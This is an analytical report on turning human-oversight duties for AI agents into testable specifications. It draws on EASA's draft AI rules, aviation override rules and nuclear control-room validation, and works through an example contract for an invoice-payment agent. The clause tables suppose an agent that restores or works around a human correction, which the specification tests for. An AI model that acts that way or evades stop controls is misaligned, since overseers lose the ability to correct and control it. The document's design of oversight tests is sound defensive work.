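EASA, the EU's aviation regulator, published proposed detailed specifications on "artificial intelligence trustworthiness" (NPA 2025-07) on 10 November 2025, according to the Czech CAA's *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07* (2025). On its page for the proposal, EASA describes it as a response to the part of the AI Act that contains Article 14. It is not yet in force. AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reports that comments closed in March 2026 and that the agency's replies were still pending in September. A second proposal will apply this general framework to particular areas of aviation.

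120magl's *How EASA is Building Trustworthy AI for Safer Skies*, an article on a drone website, summarises DS.AI.170, the clause on human-centred design. The AI system must give operators explanations they can use during operations and support shared awareness of the situation. It must also let people and AI reassign tasks between them as conditions change, and help them manage errors.

In a paper for Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) describes the human role in the more familiar terms of training, responsibility, alerting, override and recovery. The agency adds that just placing a human "in the loop" is not enough, and suggests asking applicants whether the role they expect of people is realistic in both normal and abnormal operations. These provisions set aims without specifying reaction times or pass marks, so they are closer to Article 14 than to section 25.1329.

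EASA also treats over-reliance as a design matter. *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, a set of slides by Waller, the agency's representative in Southeast Asia, shows EASA moving over-reliance from its ethics objectives to human factors. This seems right, since engineers can measure over-reliance by planting errors.

The exclusions matter more for judging whether the cockpit comparison holds. According to 120magl, the specifications cover AI that assists people or works with them, but not systems whose failure could be catastrophic, systems that keep learning in operation, or hybrid AI with a high safety impact. Waller's slides appear to give large language models as an example of hybrid AI. If the final text keeps these exclusions, an agent built on a language model could not use this framework for the flight functions that the override rules were written to protect. EASA told Halldale's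 *Navigating the Runway* that it was deliberately limiting how critical the first AI systems may be.

The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, objected in the same article to rules that might give AI even limited operational authority where safety is critical. In their joint position, ECA & IFALPA (2025) want humans to retain full control and accountability in all operations.

EASA is nevertheless preparing for more automation. Its draft concept paper of June 2026, opened for comment until August, covers operations in which the person is remote or absent (EASA, 2026). A flight school's head of training, quoted in Halldale's article, says the agency divides such systems into level 3A, where a person can override the AI's decisions, and level 3B, where nobody can.

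### Ritual and legitimacy

Even a specification that suits agents can do harm if the law requires it. In its study of how people use its agents, Anthropic argues that requiring approval of every action would create friction without necessarily making anyone safer. In its experiment, testers refused only 14% of the dangerous commands, yet under a law that merely required prompts, every careless approval would have counted as oversight.

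The objection is strongest against rules that prescribe what overseers do. It is weaker against a rule on how many planted errors they must catch, because overseers who click through prompts without reading them will miss too many. This test can also become a ritual if staff learn to recognise the planted errors, so the test writers have to keep changing them.

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), a survey of 41 policies, Ben Green argues more broadly that people are mostly unable to do what these policies expect of them, and that the policies therefore legitimise faulty and controversial algorithms. An agency can answer its critics by pointing to the official who makes the final decision. If the official misses an error, the agency and the vendor can both avoid blame.

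JOLT Digest gives an example from outside government, the fatal crash of an Uber self-driving test car. Uber settled with the victim's family, while prosecutors charged the safety driver with negligent homicide. The article calls the driver a "liability sponge" for failures in the automation's design. It also says that social workers who use predictive algorithms are often the first blamed for biased results.

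Testable specifications answer part of Green's objection. If overseers can't catch a system's errors, a test with a pass mark should show this before the system goes into use. Green's own remedy includes a similar check. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm at all and show evidence that the proposed oversight works, and the public would then have to review and approve that case.

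A recruitment agent that ranks applicants by a worthless personality score could still pass every oversight test if it had a perfect stop button and an attentive recruiter, and the results would make it look respectable. Green is right that regulators can't use oversight rules to decide whether a system should exist. Regulators should not accept a certificate for the interface as evidence that the ranking is fair.

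### Ten candidate clauses

The last column of the table rates the evidence that each clause would help with AI agents. This evidence is often weaker than the evidence from the industry the clause comes from.

| Clause | Source rule | Equivalent for an agent | Test | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-action stop | Section 25.1329: quick disengagement controls | One action on any screen blocks new tool calls | Press stop while the model is frozen and time the last call | Moderate: long use in aircraft and machines |
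| Independent second stop | FAA circular; NRC policy on manual controls | Another route that does not use the agent's software | Disable the main stop and use the other | Moderate: shared faults are well known, but nobody knows how common they are here |
| Defined safe state | IEEE 603; ISO 13850 | A written list of what must be true after a stop | Stop practice runs at random moments and count failures | Moderate: sound in principle, untested |
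| No fighting the overseer | Section 25.1329 on override; circular on trim | The agent cannot restore or work around a correction | Correct records and look for reversals through every tool | Moderate: fatal accident in aviation, analogy for agents |
| Announced mode changes | Section 25.1329 on mode display | The screen announces a new model, tool or approval setting | Change one and ask the overseer what the agent may now do | Weak: analogy only |
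| Ranked alarms | Section 25.1322 | A fixed table ranks alarms by urgency | Raise several and record which the overseer handles first | Mixed: students did better with grouping by priority |
| Alarm-rate limit | EEMUA 191; ISA-18.2 | A limit per person, across all agents | Count alarms on ordinary and bad days | Weak for any exact figure |
| Response-time margin | NUREG-1852; FAA failure tests | The time available exceeds the time required | Time ordinary staff in surprise drills | Strong for the principle, weak for the size of the margin |
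| Indicated bypass | NRC requirement for automatic indication | The screen shows every disabled hold, limit or monitor | Disable each one and check the screen | Moderate: accident experience |
| Seeded-fault detection rate | No direct equivalent; closest to NUREG-0711 | Overseers catch a minimum share of planted errors | Plant errors and count catches and needless objections | Strong that it exposes careless approval, weak for a pass mark |

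Requirements for the stops, the safe state and the bypass display could go into a standard soon, because engineers can check them without test subjects and the results don't depend on how alert anyone is. Alarm rates and response times need trials with the people who will do the job.

Mode changes can undermine oversight. If someone switched on automatic approval last week and the user still thinks the agent will ask before it pays, the user is not really supervising it. The evidence on this is weak, mainly because nobody has run the experiment, which would cost little.

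### Design rules, performance requirements and process requirements

One way to regulate stop controls is a design rule that requires every screen to have a button that stops the agent with one action. An inspector can verify this in minutes, and a small company knows what to build. However, a button that takes forty seconds to work would still comply, and the rule doesn't cover agents that run without a screen.

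A performance requirement sets a result, such as no new tool call starting more than two seconds after someone presses stop, and lets the provider decide how to achieve it. The requirement can still apply when the technology changes, but somebody has to choose the time limit and define the test. The test must specify whether the clock starts when the person presses stop or when the server receives the command, because a poor connection could delay the command by the whole two seconds.

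A process requirement makes the provider work out how quickly its agent needs to stop, test this with suitable users and keep the results for the regulator. It is useful where the right stopping time varies from task to task. However, a company can meet the requirement by thoroughly documenting a bad design.

Aviation uses more than one of these approaches. Section 25.1329 specifies where the disengagement controls go. It also forbids hazardous results from an override but leaves the method of preventing them to the manufacturer. EASA's *Human factors in rotorcraft design* (2019) proposed provisions to make helicopter designers consider human factors systematically, which is closer to regulating the design process.

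For agents, design rules make the most sense for the two stops and the bypass display, where the alternatives are clearly worse. The ban on fighting the overseer works better as a performance requirement, because an agent can undo a correction in ways that a design rule would not cover. Response times and alarm limits depend so much on the task that the law should probably require a method for setting them and let the provider choose the numbers, subject to challenge.

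### How a private standard becomes binding

Lawmakers rarely write this kind of detail themselves. The NRC made IEEE 603 binding by naming it in a regulation, 10 CFR 50.55a(h), which cites the 1991 edition and a correction sheet dated 30 January 1995 without reproducing the standard. The Director of the Federal Register must approve such incorporation by reference, which gives the private standard's requirements the force of regulation.

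Only the edition that the regulation names is binding. IEEE published new editions in 1998, 2009 and 2018, but a new edition is not binding until the NRC completes a rulemaking to adopt it, like the one it proposed in 2025. An applicant may use an alternative if the NRC agrees that it provides an acceptable level of quality and safety. An old standard is tolerable for reactors that run for sixty years, but a standard for AI agents could be out of date before inspectors begin to use it.

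The European route is less direct. The Commission asks the standards bodies for a harmonised standard, their committees draft it, national members comment and vote, and the Commission decides whether to cite the result in the Official Journal. Citation creates a presumption of conformity for systems that follow the standard, while a company that uses another method has to prove that the method satisfies Article 14. Few small companies will want to do that, so the standard may bind small companies almost as firmly as an American regulation would. If the standards bodies don't produce a suitable standard, the AI Act allows the Commission to write common specifications, which carry the same presumption.

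In 2016, the Court of Justice held in *James Elliott Construction* that a harmonised standard forms part of EU law even though private bodies write it. In 2024, the Court found an overriding public interest in disclosing such standards. A company may still have to pay a standards body for a copy. The draft on human oversight, for example, costs €105.20, and overseers' representatives who want to comment have to pay as well.

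The choice of route affects what a clause can safely contain. Ten alarms in ten minutes is a reasonable default in a European standard, because a provider with good evidence for another figure can use that figure instead. The same number in Article 14 would apply to both recruitment software and heart monitors, and changing it would take new legislation.

### Checklists, experiments and the nuclear model

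Someone still has to check whether a binding clause is being followed. Langer, Lazar and Baum imagine a checklist with items such as whether the overseer "has been made aware" of the tendency to overtrust AI. Other items might limit how long someone may oversee a system without a break, or specify the skills they need. An auditor could complete such a checklist in an afternoon, but nobody can say when the list itself is complete. Without concrete standards, almost any arrangement could pass, because a company can always explain afterwards why its approach was the best possible. Small companies without compliance staff bear most of the uncertainty.

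Experiments are more informative than checks against guidelines, but much more expensive. The NRC's review model, NUREG-0711, shows how a regulator can use both. The designer first checks a sample of displays and controls against guidelines. An item passes only if every instance of it complies fully. Each failure becomes a "human engineering discrepancy", and the designer has to consider whether the same mistake might occur elsewhere. After resolving the significant discrepancies, the designer runs an integrated system validation, which tests the hardware, software, procedures and people together.

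Under the rules for this validation, the team that runs it may work for the designer's company but must never have worked on the design. The test subjects are licensed operators, not engineers or trainers. The designer should not choose people who took part in earlier evaluations or crews known to be good. The sample should reflect the experience and ages of the people who will do the job, and the tests should include the smallest crew the plant may run with.

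Operators work in a simulator that reproduces the whole control room, including displays irrelevant to the scenario, since these can distract people. Noise and lighting should match the real room, and information should arrive with the same delays as in the plant. Each crew gets a similar range of scenarios in a varied order. The NRC advises against assigning scenarios at random, because random assignment evens out differences only when there are many crews.

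The designer decides in advance which measures determine whether the design passes and which only help to explain the result. Response time might be a pass-or-fail measure, while workload might help to diagnose a slow response. Each measure needs a criterion, and NUREG-0711 gives four possible bases for it. For the invoice agent, they could work like this:

| Basis | Criterion for the invoice agent |
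|---|---|
| Requirement from an engineering analysis | The employee holds a forged payment before the bank's deadline |
| Benchmark from one accepted system | The employee catches at least as many forgeries as the same staff did without the agent |
| Norm from many earlier systems | None exists yet |
| Expert judgement | Fraud specialists agree on an acceptable number of misses |

The benchmark is probably the most useful for AI agents. Nobody needs to know the ideal detection rate to use it, and it shows whether a company was safer before it bought the agent, which is what the company should care about.

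To validate the agent, the vendor would build a copy of the accounts system and a simulated bank, with realistic delays. Customers' finance staff would work through ordinary days, and would also deal with a forged change of account, a takeover of the company's mailbox and a stop in the middle of a transfer.

The number of planted errors matters more than one might expect. If employees catch 90% of forgeries, their chance of catching *n* in a row is 0.9ⁿ, which first falls below 5% at 29:

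0.9²⁸ ≈ 5.2%; 0.9²⁹ ≈ 4.7%

A perfect score on 29 forgeries therefore gives reasonable confidence that the true rate is above 90%. A score of ten out of ten would not, because employees who catch only 80% would achieve it about 11% of the time. The test is harsh, though, because employees who catch 95% would catch all 29 only 23% of the time. A test that allows one miss needs 46 forgeries to give the same confidence. The calculation also assumes that every attempt is independent, so 29 catches by one careful employee are little evidence of how well a colleague covering for them would do.

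The NRC expects a new validation when a plant change alters people's tasks or makes them more demanding, but not when the change is minor. By that reasoning, a vendor that replaces the agent's model should usually test again, since the new model may make different mistakes for the employee to catch.

These details are guidance, and the regulation behind them requires little more than "state-of-the-art human factors principles" in the control room. Lawmakers could divide the rules for AI agents in the same way, putting a short duty to demonstrate effective oversight in the law and explaining in a published procedure how the authority will accept that duty being met.

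### A specification for the invoice agent

The AI Act does not cover the invoice agent, so a company would have to write this specification into its contract with the vendor. It assumes an employee is on duty whenever payments go out.

| Subject | Requirement | What rests on evidence | What is judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | One action works on every screen; no new payment starts after 2 seconds; shutdown ends within 60 seconds | One action, from aviation and machinery practice | Both times |
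| Second stop | The bank can suspend the agent's access within 5 minutes, by a route outside the company's software | Independence, from nuclear practice | The time |
| Safe state | Engineers stop 100 practice runs at random moments and find no double payment, missing transfer or usable unverified account | How payment systems fail | The number of runs |
| Corrections | The agent restores or works around none of 50 corrections | The danger of opposing an operator, from aviation accidents | The number of corrections |
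| Mode changes | A new model, tool or approval setting stays on screen until the employee acknowledges it | Little | The whole requirement |
| New accounts | A payment stays on hold until the employee has phoned the supplier and typed the number from the contract | People miss dangers that a prompt leaves out | The choice of remedy |
| Response time | A payment waits 60 minutes after an alarm about it appears; the slowest of ten employees can hold it with a margin of 40% | The method, from nuclear practice | The margin and the number of employees |
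| Alarm rate | The employee gets at most one alarm per ten minutes on average; above 10 in ten minutes, the software holds all payments that are not exempt | Partly: later experiments support a limit of this order | The exact limits, mostly set by engineers |
| False alarms | At least one alarm in three is real | People respond less to unreliable alarms | The share |
| Bypass | The payment screen shows every disabled hold or limit, which returns after 8 hours | Automatic display, from nuclear practice | The time |
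| Detection | Ten employees together catch 29 of 29 forged account changes and reject at most 13 of 261 genuine ones | The sample size, which follows from the 90% target | The target and the limit on needless rejections |
| Retesting | The vendor repeats the tests after changing the model, tools or approval screen, and every year | Retesting after changes, from nuclear practice | The yearly interval |

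The response-time line can be checked against the earlier example, in which an employee in a meeting took 41 minutes to hold a payment. That leaves 19 minutes of the hour, a margin equal to 46% of the response time. If the meeting ran slightly longer, the system would fail the test, and the company would have to lengthen the hold or send the alarm to a second person as well.

The detection test takes only 14.5 hours in total, at three minutes for each of 290 decisions. That is about an hour and a half per employee, and €580 in wages at €40 an hour. Building the simulated bank would cost far more, but a vendor could use it for every customer. Because one change in ten is forged in this test, employees will expect forgeries much more than they do at work, so the company should also plant a few during practice runs spread over the year.

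Vendors will object to some of the numbers and may have better ones. A vendor whose agent needs three minutes for an orderly shutdown could show that new payments stop at once and that the longer shutdown leaves fewer tasks half-finished. The hold on new accounts is the last requirement to give up, because it keeps a payment where it is until someone verifies it.
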